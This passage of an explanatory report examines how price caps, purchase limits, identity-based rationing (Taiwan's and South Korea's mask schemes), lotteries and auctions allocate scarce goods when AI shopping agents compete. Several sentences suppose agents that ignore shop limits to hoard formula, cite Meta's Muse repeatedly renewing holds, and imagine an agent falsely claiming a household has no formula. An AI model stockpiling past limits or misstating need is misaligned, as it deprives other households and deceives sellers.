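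A price cap makes buying first more valuable. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 households in the table have agents that always beat everyone else, and that the price is $22. If each agent buys one unit, the other households' chance of getting one falls only from 91% to about 87%. If each buys three, the agents take all 900 units and the other households get none. The danger comes mostly from agents that stock up, which a cap makes cheaper.

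Price caps weaken one reason to buy early. People hurry to buy when they expect the price to rise, as the rice episode of 2008 showed, and a believable 10% limit means it can't rise much for a month. But the limit expires. If an agent read that the cap would end on Friday and expected the price to jump from $22 to $57, it would have every reason to buy on Thursday, as would every other agent that read the same notice. Officials often extend these limits, which helps, particularly if they announce the extension well before the deadline.

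A price cap taking effect could set off the same rush. Chakraborti and Roberts suggest that people in states with long-standing price-gouging laws had learned to expect shortages when an emergency began. An AI shopper could expect them without that experience, because it could look up the emergency declaration, the list of covered goods and records of past shortages in a few seconds. It is unknown whether agents would behave this way, and much would depend on their instructions.

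Purchasing agents could also make the laws easier to enforce. New York's test partly depends on what the same goods cost elsewhere in the area, which an agent that compares ten shops before every purchase can check much faster than a person can. The agent could flag a price above the legal limit and draft the complaint. It could also refuse to pay, although a parent who is almost out of formula would probably want it to pay first and complain afterwards.

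Only the federal anti-hoarding rule restricts how much a buyer may hold, and applying it to households would be difficult. The government would first have to add infant formula to the list of goods the rule covers. Someone would then have to decide how many tubs are reasonable for one baby and find out how many an agent had bought across a dozen shops.

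## Purchase limits and rationing by identity

A purchase limit caps how much one customer, account or household may buy. A shop that limits formula to two tubs per customer is deciding how much is reasonable for one baby. In March 2020, the British supermarket Sainsbury's allowed three of any grocery item and two of the most sought-after ones, such as toilet paper, while Aldi allowed four.

### How low the limit has to be

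In the earlier panic-buying example, a shop had 1,500 packs for 1,000 households that normally buy one each. When 300 of them took three packs each, the last 100 households got none. With a limit of two per household, the 300 would take 600 packs and the other 700 households would take one each, leaving 200 packs on the shelf.

A limit also makes it less urgent to buy early. If everyone wants three packs and there is no limit, the shelf serves only 500 households, so anyone who expects a panic has good reason to hurry. With a limit of two, it serves 750. With a limit of one, the stock covers every household even if all of them panic, and nobody gains by rushing. A run can't leave any household without a pack if the limit multiplied by the number of households is no more than the stock, provided people don't come back the next day.

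Most limits in 2020 were looser than that. O'Connell and colleagues estimate that a limit of two packs would have done little to reduce British panic buying, because it doesn't restrict customers who want only one.

Purchase limits may alarm people. Ma and Liao (2022), in *Buying to Cope With Scarcity During Public Emergencies*, found in surveys and experiments that scarcity worsens panic buying, partly because people feel less in control. They studied scarcity in general, but a sign limiting customers to two packs is fairly strong evidence that a product is scarce.

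In experiments described in *How Purchase Limits Can Backfire During Disaster Preparedness* (Hofer, 2026), Adriana Rossiter Hofer and colleagues at the University of Arkansas asked people how much bottled water and other essentials they would buy before a natural disaster. People said they would buy more when the limit was higher, because they treated it as a suggestion of how much to take. A high limit also made them expect to regret overbuying, which reduced the amount they would buy, but this effect was weaker. Messages appealing to social norms reduced stockpiling only when there was no limit. The participants were responding to imagined storms, and people may buy differently when they have to pay for the water and carry it home.

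Hofer recommends setting the limit near what a typical household in the area uses. This is sensible for most customers but hard on a family of six, which gets the same two packs as someone living alone.

Announcing limits at the right time may reduce the alarm. Timothy Neal, who with Michael Keane built the index of consumer panic described earlier, suggested that supermarkets announce limits at the same time as the government announces restrictions. The two had found that such government announcements set off the panic, so a limit introduced a day later would come after the rush had begun.

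### What the limit counts

A limit of two per account does little to stop a buyer with many accounts. In the example of 1,000 units priced at $20 and worth $35 on resale, ten resellers with 50 accounts each can buy all 1,000 without breaking the limit. Each makes $1,500 before fees. The 3,000 people who want the product have at least six times as many accounts, but under first come, first served, the 500 fastest accounts can buy every unit.

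Ticket brokers have bought accounts for far less than the $30 each would earn here, and an account can be reused at the next sale.

Other kinds of limit are harder to get around, but each excludes some honest buyers. The last column assumes ten resellers, a limit of two and, where relevant, five delivery addresses per reseller.

| Limit per | How resellers get around it | Honest buyers it hurts | Units the ten resellers get |
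|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Order again | Large families | Up to 1,000 |
| Account | Open or buy more accounts | Large families | 1,000 |
| Delivery address | Use friends' addresses | Shared houses, shelters | 100 |
| Verified person | Pay other people to buy | People without the right document | 20 |

Under a per-person limit, the resellers would have to recruit 490 other people to buy all 1,000 units. Paying each helper $10 would still leave $20 of profit per helper, but recruiting that many people is slow, and some of them would tell others about the scheme.

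U.S. federal law already limits how much pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be made into methamphetamine, one person may buy in a day and in a month. Buyers show identification, and many states connect their pharmacies to a shared electronic log that blocks sales over the limit. Methamphetamine makers responded by sending groups of people to each buy the legal amount.

### Taiwan's mask ration

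The closest recent case of a government rationing an essential good by identity across a whole population is masks in 2020. Taiwan first tried a looser rule. On February 1, convenience stores and drugstores began selling government-requisitioned masks for NT$8 each, with a limit of three per person per day. People kept complaining online that they couldn't find any, according to *Evolving public behavior and attitudes towards COVID-19 and face masks in Taiwan*.

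Three masks a day is 21 a week. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* reports that Taiwan's factories were then making about two million masks a day for some 23 million people. That is about 0.6 masks per person per week.

On February 6 the government switched to a limit tied to the national health insurance card. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Strategies for supplying face masks to the population of Taiwan*, counted 6,505 pharmacies and health centers selling masks at the start. A purchase went like this:

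1. The buyer came on the right day. Card numbers ending in an odd digit could buy on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, those ending in an even digit on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, and anyone on Sunday.
2. The pharmacist put the card in a reader, which showed what that person had already bought, at any participating outlet.
3. A person with allowance left could buy two masks every seven days (four for a child) at NT$5 each, or about 17 US cents.
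4. The pharmacist recorded the sale, so the next pharmacy would refuse a second purchase.

Giving 23 million people two masks each would have taken 46 million masks a week, more than three times what the factories could make. Residents therefore got an average of only 0.5 masks in the first week. The card kept people from buying more than two masks a week, but those who reached a pharmacy after it had sold out could still end up with none.

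Taiwan relaxed its mask ration as production grew. *The Effect of a Name-Based Mask Rationing Plan in Taiwan* reports that capacity rose from two million masks a day in late January to ten million in late February, enough for about three per person per week. The government raised the adult limit to three a week from March 5 and to nine every two weeks from April 9. Sales peaked in mid-April at about five masks per resident per week.

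Liu and colleagues concluded that the distribution was fair because the buyers' ages closely matched those of the population. Several of the researchers worked for Taiwan's disease-control agency, so they were evaluating their own government's policy. Their comparison covers age, sex and district but not income, and it uses a population register that leaves out foreign workers.

The online version distributed masks less evenly. Orders placed through the website and app alone did not match the population in six of the age groups, and buyers had to wait at least a week for delivery to a shop. A ration that people could claim only through software would therefore have been worse. Taiwan later let people order at convenience-store kiosks, partly to help older people who don't use the internet. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare reports that it sold about 1.4 billion masks through the pharmacy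 scheme and about 230 million through the app, website and kiosks.

The people left out of Taiwan's mask rationing plan were mostly foreigners. The first version excluded about 50,000 who had no insurance card (Lee, 2020, *Foreign nationals without NHI cards left out of mask rationing plan*). Within two days the government agreed to accept passports and residence certificates, but tourists did not qualify (Taiwan Food and Drug Administration, 2020, *Foreigners without Taiwanese health insurance cards can still get masks*).

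Some people still couldn't get masks after the scheme accepted another document. A month later, Ying-da Wong, who runs a shelter for migrant workers, wrote in *Can Migrant Workers Purchase Face Masks with Their Photo IDs?* (2020) that the scheme missed more than 20,000 fishermen whom employers had recruited abroad for offshore boats. Some employers kept their workers' cards. Live-in carers often couldn't leave the house to queue, or needed more than two masks because they took patients to hospital. Some pharmacies refused anyone without an insurance card, perhaps because typing in a passport number held up the line. Wong had no count for most of these problems and thought employers did not confiscate cards very often.

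### South Korea's shared server

South Korea's shortage was just as bad. *Partnerships supporting policies* (Paek and Hove, 2023) reports that masks that had cost 500 to 800 won in early 2019 cost 10,000 won in February 2020, and that online stock sold out instantly even at extortionate prices. The government banned exports, ordered producers to release 80% of each day's output to designated sellers, and fixed the price at 1,500 won, a little over a dollar.

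From March 9, each person could buy two masks a week. The last digit of their birth year determined which weekday they could buy on, and anyone who missed their day could buy on the weekend. Relatives could buy for children under 10 and people over 80 (INGSA, *Implemented mask rationing system to purchase of two masks per week*, 2020).

The national agency that reviews health-insurance claims ran a server on which pharmacies and farm-cooperative groceries had to enter every mask sale. According to UNDP's *Stabilization of Mask Supply and Distribution* (2020), the server prevented anyone from buying more than two masks. Sellers complained at first that the server was slow, but queues became noticeably shorter.

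Sales records stayed private, but the agency published each pharmacy's stock in real time, and within three weeks programmers had built about 200 apps and web services that showed people where to find masks. Software that tracks stock helps some buyers in the memory-chip market buy before others, but it could do little damage here because even the first person to arrive could get only two masks.

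South Korea raised the limit to three in late April and ended the scheme on May 31. The export ban and rising production also helped the recovery, so the server's contribution is hard to estimate.

Foreigners again had to wait, because the scheme was open only to people with national health insurance until April 20, when the government extended it to any registered foreign resident, according to INGSA's *Expanded mask rationing system to include foreigners* (2020). The Nation Thailand reported that about 1.2 million foreigners were insured at the time. Seoul gave out about 100,000 masks to foreigners who were uninsured or struggled with Korean, according to 10 Magazine.

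Both countries rationed one standardized product whose price and supply the government controlled. Infant formula would be harder to ration because babies of different ages need different amounts, but birth records would solve most of that problem. Rationing food as a whole would be much harder.

A limit also lets people buy goods without ensuring that they can afford them. *Market Equilibria With Buying Rights* (2025) models a shortage in which an authority gives each buyer the right to a share of the stock, and measures "frustration", the fraction of that share the buyer fails to get. If nobody may trade the rights, frustration can easily reach 1, meaning the buyer gets nothing. If people can sell them, it stays at or below one half, because poorer buyers use the money from selling rights in one round to buy in the next. That may work for someone who can wait a week for masks, but not for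 a family that needs formula today.

### Fuel limits in 2026

Most of this year's purchase limits on essential goods have been on fuel. In *Panic Buying and Delivery Delays Drive Diesel Shortages in Thailand*, Tomas (2026) blamed the March shortage on both worried drivers and late tankers. Srisuk (2026) reported in *Ambulances in Chiang Mai Warn 500-Baht Fuel Cap May Cost Lives* that stations there limited each vehicle to 500 baht of fuel a day, and that the head of a rescue foundation asked them to relax the rule for ambulances. A limit set in money allows less fuel as prices rise. At 30 baht a liter, 500 baht buys about 17 liters, and at 40 baht it buys 12.5.

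India aimed its limit at businesses. State-owned oil companies were holding diesel at Rs 95.20 a liter at Delhi's pumps while charging bulk users Rs 134.50, so factories and telecom companies began filling up at ordinary stations. According to The Hitavada's *Centre limits diesel sales to 200 litres per vehicle in a day* (2026), the government barred industrial, commercial and institutional users from those stations in June and limited diesel sales to 200 liters per customer or vehicle per day. Stations could sell diesel only into a vehicle's tank or an approved container. The order was to last up to 90 days.

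A family car holds perhaps 50 liters, so the limit hardly affected motorists. But a buyer who should have been paying the bulk price could still save nearly Rs 7,900 a day on each vehicle. In late September, industrial buyers were still turning to the pumps, and the private chains Jio-bp and Nayara had reportedly imposed their own limits (Sahoo, 2026, *Jio-BP, Nayara Energy Impose Limits On Diesel Purchases, PSUs To Follow*).

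Ukrainian drone strikes on refineries caused the shortage in Russia. Stations in Moscow and other big cities had begun to ease their limits by late July, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Gas Stations Begin Easing Purchase Limits* (2026), but they brought them back in August. The Russian figures in this table come from *Moscow fuel stations reimpose purchase limits amid shortages* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard.

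| Seller | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Jio-bp, India, September | 50 liters of diesel | Customer per day |
| Nayara, India, September | 70 to 200 liters of diesel, depending on the outlet | Transaction |
| Rosneft, all of Russia, August | 30 liters of gasoline | Vehicle |
| Tatneft, Moscow, August | 50 liters of gasoline | Vehicle |
| Gazprom Neft, Moscow, August | 60 liters of gasoline | Vehicle |
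| Gazprom Neft's automated stations, Moscow, August | 40 liters of gasoline or diesel | Customer |

No chain could see what a driver had bought from another, so a Moscow driver could in principle have bought 140 liters from Rosneft, Tatneft and Gazprom Neft in one day. Tank size still did much to limit purchases, because the driver would have had nowhere to put most of that fuel.

A loose purchase limit at a fuel pump can restrict resellers more than a strict one on a website. A reseller who wants 1,000 liters at 30 liters a visit has to fill up 34 times. If each visit means half an hour in the queue, that takes 17 hours, and the reseller also needs a car and somewhere to store the fuel. A reseller who wants 1,000 tubs of formula at two per account needs 500 accounts, and a script can place the orders in minutes. The limit at the pump also delays honest drivers, since someone who uses 60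 liters a week has to queue twice.

Some governments have gone further and tied fuel purchases to a record. Sri Lanka distributes fuel through a national QR-code system, which its government decided in August to keep because of the conflicts in the Middle East, according to Daily FT's *QR fuel distribution to continue* (2026). Tying a ration to a document gives people a reason to forge it. In Myanmar, people have used duplicate vehicle licenses to draw other drivers' fuel, and the broadcaster DVB reported that the victims would get separate codes.

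### Ten shops in ten minutes

Per-shop purchase limits constrain an AI agent less than a human shopper, because the agent can quickly order from every online shop in town. Suppose a town has ten shops, each with 100 tubs of baby formula and a limit of two per customer, and 1,000 households that need one tub each. Few parents would drive to all ten shops, but an agent told to make sure the baby never runs out could order two tubs from each within minutes, for $400 plus delivery. If fifty households, or one in twenty, used such agents, they would buy the town's entire stock without exceeding any shop's limit.

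If the shops shared a record and applied the limit of two across all of them, the same 50 households could take only 100 tubs. The other 950 would have 900 to buy, so 50 would miss out instead of all 950.

Shared purchase records reduce buyers' privacy, and health-related purchases are sensitive. South Korea temporarily allowed sellers to collect and store residents' registration numbers and purchase histories. In Taiwan, the insurance database that already held diagnoses and prescriptions began storing mask purchases too, according to *The Perspectives of Community Pharmacists Toward the Name-Based Rationing System*.

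To enforce a limit, a shop only needs to know whether a person has any allowance left this week. A central server could therefore answer yes or no, storing a single number per person and erasing it every Sunday. The server would still need a reliable list of people. Taiwan and South Korea had one in their national insurance systems, but the United States has no equivalent that covers everyone. If one large retailer kept the list, that retailer would get a detailed view of its rivals' customers.

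### Agents that keep to the limit

The maker of an AI shopper could avoid some of this by having it treat "two per customer" as two per household across all shops and accounts, since it already has a record of what it has bought for the household. Shops would not have to share purchase data, but the AI company would hold the whole purchase history.

This would help a great deal if most agents did it. If 300 of the town's 1,000 households had AI shoppers and each bought one tub, 700 tubs would remain for the other 700 households. But if 30 of the 300 used software that ignored the rule and bought 20 tubs each, only 130 would remain. A small minority can undo the restraint of the rest, and resellers would be in that minority from the start.

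AI companies also have a commercial reason not to make their agents respect purchase limits. In a shortage, a parent will prefer an agent that comes back with six tubs to one that stops at two. This can happen without any company acting badly, because the agent only has to follow the user's instructions, as Meta's Muse did when it kept renewing holds on The RealReal. A legal duty on every provider would remove careful companies' disadvantage, but it would be hard to enforce on a script that someone runs at home. To enforce the limit itself, a shop would need technical proof of whom each agent acts for.

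## Lotteries, queues and auctions in place of first come, first served

A purchase limit, even one tied to an insurance card as in Taiwan, doesn't determine who goes without when there isn't enough stock for everyone. A seller could decide by lottery, waiting list or auction instead of serving whoever orders first. Much of the evidence on these alternatives comes from appointments at public offices, which are free or cheap and can't be obtained elsewhere.

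### The market in free appointments

In 2014, many Syrian refugees in Lebanon tried to get German visas to study or join relatives. German consulates noticed that new interview slots were taken almost at once, yet many of the people booked never came. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) reports that scalpers were booking slots under invented names and selling them for up to $500 each in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. The German Foreign Office delayed returning cancelled slots to the website, added slots and gave some out by email, but the scalpers carried on. The Foreign Office also asked these economists for help, and their work appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2021.

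They collected similar cases from the US consulate in Chennai, the Irish immigration service in Dublin and American driver's license offices. The case closest to a medicine shortage is in China, where scalpers have sold tickets to see doctors at prestigious hospitals for up to 50 times the official price.

### Driving tests in Britain

Learner drivers in Britain waited an average of 22 weeks for a test in September 2025, up from just over five in February 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). The official weekday fee is £62, but some learners paid resellers up to £500. Of 21,656 people who answered a government call for evidence, 31% had used a reseller. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower.

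The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, did not check that the person booking was the learner named on the booking. Resellers booked slots with real learners' licence numbers, sometimes without the learners' knowledge. A customer then booked any test, however distant, and the reseller swapped the two. The swap function was meant to let instructors move their most prepared pupils to earlier tests, and some swaps were honest. But the number of swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. By September 2025, DVSA's bot protection handled about 50 million requests a day, five times as many as a year earlier, and bot developers defeated one of its main defenses within a day.

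The government changed the driving test booking rules in 2026. Since March, learners may change a booking only twice, and since June they may move it only to one of the three nearest test centers (DVSA, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*). Since May it has been illegal to book a test for someone else, and learners may not use services that scan the site for cancellations. Swaps now require an identity check, but ordinary bookings do not because DVSA decided against extra checks for now (DVSA, *Changes to the driving test booking rules*, 2026).

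The early results look mixed. The share of appointments still open to book rose from 7.7% at the end of March to 11.8% at the end of July, according to DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026). Over the same months, the median time between booking a test and taking it also rose, from 9.0 to 11.1 weeks. DVSA had expected the longer wait because learners could no longer use unofficial services to find earlier dates. It had also hired examiners and carried out a record 197,295 tests in July, so the new rules don't account for all of the extra availability. By October the official wait had fallen below 20 weeks, after about 2.16 million tests in a year (Jervis, 2026, *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*).

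DVSA still releases each new week of tests at 6:00 a.m. on a Monday, 24 weeks ahead, and gives them to whoever books earliest.

### How a scalper profits from a free slot

Hakimov and colleagues modeled this kind of booking system. Suppose an office offers 15 appointments, and 20 people each want one. The scalper pays a fixed setup cost and announces a price. Each person then either pays the scalper or tries to book directly.

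The scalper's software books all 15 slots under invented names as soon as they appear. For each paying customer, it cancels one booking and immediately rebooks the slot under the customer's name. An identity check at the office doesn't help, because the booking is then in the customer's real name. Returning cancelled slots at random times favors the scalper, whose software checks for openings constantly.

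The scalper books every slot in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. People who value an appointment above the scalper's price buy one, and people who apply directly get nothing. The scalper enters whenever expected sales cover the fixed cost.

A scalper can create a shortage by blocking every slot, even when there are enough for everyone. This is much like cornering a market, except that the scalper doesn't have to pay for the goods.

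Offices often consider asking for a deposit that they refund at the appointment. In the model by Hakimov and colleagues, a deposit keeps scalpers out when there are enough slots for everyone, but not necessarily when there are too few. Their online appendix gives an example with 20 people and 15 slots, where the value of a slot ranges from 10 to 100, the setup cost is 100 and the deposit is 2. The scalper charges 28, sells about 14 slots and expects a profit of 259.

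### Drawing the winners

Their alternative is a batch lottery, which collects requests over a period and draws winners at random, so speed does not matter. The office might take requests all day, each with a name, and hold the draw in the evening. If someone cancels, the slot goes into the next day's draw.

In a lottery with 20 requests for 15 slots, each request has a 75% chance of winning. A request sent in by the scalper has the same chance, so customers have no reason to pay for one. The scalper could win slots under invented names but couldn't pass them on, because a cancelled slot goes to the next day's winners. In equilibrium the scalper stays out, and everyone applies directly.

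In a second possible outcome, the scalper threatens to send in 10,000 false requests unless somebody buys, which would cut each honest applicant's chance to about 0.15%. If false requests are free, someone who badly wants a slot might pay to prevent this. Hakimov and colleagues proved that, when there are too few slots, such a threat can never bring in more than 0.55 times the highest value anyone could put on a slot, so a scalper with a higher setup cost stays out. A deposit works much better here than in a race, because the scalper would lose money on every slot won under a false name. With any deposit, the only equilibrium outcome in the model is that the scalper stays out.

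The scheme needs both the draw and the check on names. If the office kept first come, first served but made names impossible to change, people would hire the scalper in advance to book in their real names. British cancellation finders offered learner drivers roughly this service. DVSA has banned them but still gives each slot to whoever books first, so a learner with fast software still has an advantage. A general-purpose AI shopper told to watch for an earlier test would do the same job as a cancellation finder, and the published rules don't mention AI agents.

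A draw would also show DVSA how many people want a test. DVSA currently counts only learners who manage to book, and the National Audit Office found that the agency couldn't tell people's bookings from those of bots.

### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues compared first come, first served with a batch lottery in an experiment with 240 participants at the Technical University of Berlin. Each group of six had one scalper and five people who might need an appointment. Each round had four slots, and either three or five people wanted one. The value of a slot to its user was drawn at random from between 50 and 100 points, and the scalper paid 150 points to enter the market. Every group played 40 rounds, switching between the two systems every ten rounds.

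The table shows averages for the last five rounds that groups played under each condition, by which time they had some experience. Payoffs are scaled up where five people wanted the four slots, to make the rows comparable.

| Rule | People wanting the 4 slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's profit, in points | Payoff per person, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
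| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20 | 55 |
| Batch lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Batch lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

Under the lottery with five applicants, scalpers entered 137 rounds in total and made a profit in two of them. Some tried to frighten buyers by flooding the draw, but this didn't make people more likely to buy in the next round.

Scalpers in the race also earned less than predicted, 23 points instead of 70. People refused to buy in about a quarter of the cases where the price was below what the slot was worth to them. Hakimov and colleagues think they may have wanted to punish the scalper. A parent who needs formula would find it harder to refuse.

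Scalping moved slots toward people who valued them more, but only slightly. In the rounds where five people competed and all four slots went to users, the winners' average rank by value was 2.88 in the race and 3.01 in the draw. Perfect sorting would have given 2.5 and pure chance 3, so scalping achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance, and the winners who bought from scalpers had to pay them.

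The experimenters' software enforced the name check perfectly, so the results apply to draws with reliable identity checks. They leave open whether a real office or shop could check identities as reliably.

### False entries

False entries are a harder problem for a shop running a lottery for goods than for a consulate running one for visa appointments. Only the person named on the booking can attend a visa interview, which makes a false entry worthless, but anyone can use a tub of formula.

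Suppose 1,000 honest people enter a draw for 100 units. Each has a 10% chance. If a reseller adds 1,000 false entries, each honest person's chance falls to 5%, and the reseller wins about 50 units. With 9,000 false entries, the reseller wins about 90. This takes enough names but not fast software. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the batch system is unlikely to work at big concerts and sports events, where checking everyone's identity is too much trouble.

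Even so, a false account is less profitable in a draw than in a race. In the earlier example, 1,000 units sell at $20 and resell for $35, with 3,000 honest buyers and a limit of one unit per account. A fast bot in a race earns $15 per account. If 1,000 false accounts enter a draw instead, each has a 25% chance of winning and earns $3.75 on average. Expected earnings therefore cover the cost of a $5 account after two draws, compared with one race.

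That protection is weaker for essential goods. In the running example of an essential good, 900 units are available at $20 for 1,000 households, and the market-clearing price is $57. If a reseller adds 1,000 false entries, each has a 45% chance of gaining $37, or about $17 on average. Each honest household's chance of winning falls from 90% to 45%. False entries are more likely to win when the shortage is milder.

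Tying each entry to an insurance card, or less reliably to a delivery address, would block most false entries, as it does for purchase limits. Charging every entrant the full price in advance and refunding the losers is easier to set up. If the item sold for $20, a thousand false entries would tie up $20,000 until the draw. That might stop a small reseller, but it would also exclude a family with less than $20 to spare that week.

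### Random queues and waiting lists

Some ticket sellers put everyone who arrives before the sale opens into an online waiting room, then give them random places in the queue. Arriving a second earlier makes no difference, so the fastest bots lose most of their advantage.

A random queue still requires the buyer, or the buyer's software, to be there when the sale opens. A nurse working on a ward at 10:00 would miss a sale that opened then, but could enter a draw at lunch if it took requests all day. People who arrive late join the back of the queue, and anything that returns to stock afterwards may go to whoever is quickest. Each browser session can also hold its own place, a loophole that Elite Events used, so without an identity check people can get extra chances by opening more sessions.

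Waiting lists are harder to scalp. If someone cancels, the next person in line gets the place, so a scalper can't pass it to a customer. But people join waiting lists before they need anything. The wait for a rental apartment in Stockholm reached 20 years, and parents put their newborns on the list. When an instructor suggested a queue for each test center, DVSA replied that this would be a significant change and that increasing capacity came first.

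A waiting list suits needs that people can predict, such as next month's insulin. It does little for a family whose usual brand of formula has just been recalled, because the family would join behind everyone who signed up just in case.

### Auctions and higher prices

In an auction, a shop could ask all 3,000 buyers for the most they would pay, sell its 1,000 units to the highest bidders and charge each winner the highest losing bid, about $35. Scalpers would have no resale profit to make. False names are useless because every winner has to pay, so an auction is the only one of these rules that needs no identity check.

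Speed doesn't matter in an auction if the bids are sealed and the seller opens them together. In 2015, Eric Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous stock trading with frequent auctions of this kind to end the race for faster connections. Speed still matters in open auctions with a fixed closing time, because sniping software bids in the last second.

A seller could also raise the price, but a partial increase leaves much of the resale profit in place. Each driving test costs DVSA about £86 to provide, and the £62 fee has not changed since 2009. Charging the full £86 would take only £24 off the £438 markup a learner pays at the top resale price of £500. A better reason to raise the fee is that it would close a £44 million annual deficit, and the money could help pay for examiners. The AA, a motoring organization, argues in *Changes to driving test booking system May 2026* (2026)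 that without more capacity, long waits will probably continue whatever the booking rules.

Auctions are a problem for essential goods because the price rises to $57 and 100 households drop out. The shop or the government could hand the extra money back. Selling 900 units at $57 instead of $20 brings in an additional $33,300, or $33.30 for each of the 1,000 households. The parent with $25 in the bank would then have $58.30, just enough for one tub. But every household would have more money to bid, so the price would probably settle above $57. To pay each household once, the shop would also need a reliable list of households, and the main advantage of an auction is that it doesn't need one.

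Chinese cities that limit the number of cars face a similar choice in allocating license plates. Some hold auctions, some hold lotteries, and researchers have studied hybrids of the two.

### When rationing serves need better than price

The economist Martin Weitzman compared price and rationing in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (1977). A household may buy a lot because it needs a lot or because it is rich, and the seller can't tell which from the purchase alone. Weitzman concluded that price works better when needs differ widely and incomes are fairly equal, and that rationing works better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal.

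In a simplified version of the model, a household facing price p buys

A − Bλp + ε

A is the amount an average household would take if the good were free, and B measures how strongly purchases respond to price. ε is how much more or less than average this household needs. λ is how much a dollar matters to it, which averages 1 and is higher for the poor. The ideal is what each household would buy if a dollar mattered equally to everyone (λ = 1).

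An equal ration ignores differences in need, so it misses the ideal by ε. A market price reflects need but also income, so it misses by B(λ − 1)p. Measured by the average squared error, the equal ration is better when

variance of ε < B²p² × variance of λ

Suppose there are 4 kilograms of rice per household, A is 6, B is 1 and the market-clearing price is $2. Half the households are rich, with λ at 0.5, and half are poor, with λ at 1.5. At average need, the rich buy 5 kilograms and the poor buy 3, so the rich get 1 kilogram too much and the poor 1 kilogram too little. The equal ration does better than the price if households' needs typically differ from the average by less than 1 kilogram.

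If the supply then falls to 3 kilograms each, the price rises to $3, and the rich buy 4.5 kilograms and the poor 1.5. The error from allocating by price grows to 1.5 kilograms, while the ration's error stays the same, so in this example a deeper shortage strengthens the case for rationing.

Rationing suits infant formula well because babies of the same age drink similar amounts, while their parents' incomes vary widely. It suits over-the-counter painkillers less well. Most households need none in a given week and a few need a lot, so an equal ration would give many boxes to households that don't need them. Prescription drugs avoid this problem because a doctor has already judged the need, and a pharmacy can ration among patients who have a prescription.

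When a good can't be divided, such as a generator or a driving test slot, a lottery is the closest alternative to an equal ration because it gives people equal chances instead of equal amounts.

The comparison holds supply fixed, so it leaves out any extra goods that a high price attracts. It also counts only who gets the good, so a poor household that falls behind on the rent to pay $57 for formula counts as being well served.

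### If everyone's software is equally fast

If every household had an AI shopper that reacted within the same second, allocation rules would differ mostly in how much a second account or a bigger budget helps a household.

| Rule | What decides who gets the good | What still gives an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Tiny differences in connection speed | More accounts, a better connection |
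| Random queue | Chance | More sessions, unless the site checks identity |
| Batch lottery, one entry per verified person | Chance | Little, except paying other people to enter |
| Waiting list | Date of joining | An agent that joins every list early |
| Sealed-bid auction | The size of the bid | Money |

When purchasing agents compete for scarce goods, first come, first served becomes a lottery decided by network delays, with no record of whether it was fair. It is also the worst rule for people without an agent, whose requests would never arrive in time. A batch lottery treats them almost as well as anyone else, because they have hours to submit a request that takes a minute to type.

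Agents could still spoil a draw by entering it for households that don't need the goods. Suppose the 1,000 households that need formula share the draw for 900 tubs with 1,000 others that have plenty at home, whose agents enter because entering is free and a spare tub might be useful. The chance for those in need falls from 90% to 45%, as it did with the reseller's false entries, although every entrant is now a real person. Identity checks wouldn't prevent this because they don't show how much formula a household already has. Requiring winners to pay at once, without refunds, would discourage some of these entries, and requiring a birth record for formula would exclude households without a baby.

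### A sudden release and the daily milk

A draw delays every purchase, since nobody gets anything until it closes. For some sales this hardly matters. The driving tests that DVSA releases on a Monday morning are 24 weeks away, so it could collect requests until Friday without delaying any test. The wait also matters little when a shop receives a single shipment of 300 generators, or when a pharmacy reopens orders for a medicine after a month without stock. Demand in these cases arrives all at once, which is when fast software has the greatest advantage.

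When milk runs short, it is better to limit every household's purchases slightly than to hold a lottery. Milk arrives daily, spoils within days, and on most days there is enough for whoever comes in. A daily lottery would force every household to plan and enter in advance because of a shortage that might occur a few days a year. Milk is also easy to divide, so if supply falls by 10%, a household that usually drinks ten liters a month can manage on nine. A lottery would leave a tenth of the requests with nothing.

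Families buy formula regularly, but it keeps for months, and restocks after a shortage arrive suddenly. If 1,000 households each want one tub a week and the shop has 900, an independent weekly draw leaves 100 households without, and about ten of those will lose again the following week. If the shop serves last week's losers before drawing among the rest, nobody loses twice in a row. Hakimov and colleagues suggest a weaker form of priority, giving more lottery tickets to people who have waited longer or have urgent needs.

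Waiting time is easy to record if entries are tied to people, but urgency is much harder to verify. If a shop held back 20 tubs of formula for families that had run out, someone would have to judge their claims. An agent told to get formula by any honest-sounding means might say that a household has none when it has six tubs.

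## Retailers' defenses and the identification of AI shoppers

A limit of one per person, or a lottery with one entry each, works only if the shop knows whom each order is for. Most online shops instead designed their defenses to detect whether a person or a program is placing the order. For years this was nearly as good as knowing whom the order was for, because hardly any honest customers used programs to place their orders.

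### How shops detect bots

Speed is the oldest sign that a shopper is automated. A person needs a few seconds to read a page and perhaps half a minute to fill in a form, so the traffic in the memory-chip case, which returned to 91 product pages every few seconds, almost certainly came from software.

Device and network details also help retailers spot automated shoppers. Every browser sends the shop its version, language and screen size, and if 10,000 visitors share the same unusual combination, they are probably one program. The IP address shows roughly where a connection comes from. Most shoppers connect from a home, an office or a phone, while large bot operations often run in data centers. The shop can also see how many accounts share an IP address, and whether a visitor browses or goes straight to one item.

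Detection software combines these clues into a score. It lets visitors with low scores through without interruption, blocks those with very high scores, and gives the rest a puzzle, such as picking out the photos that contain a bus. The puzzles rely on tasks that are easy for people and hard for software, but few such tasks remain now that AI models can understand images.

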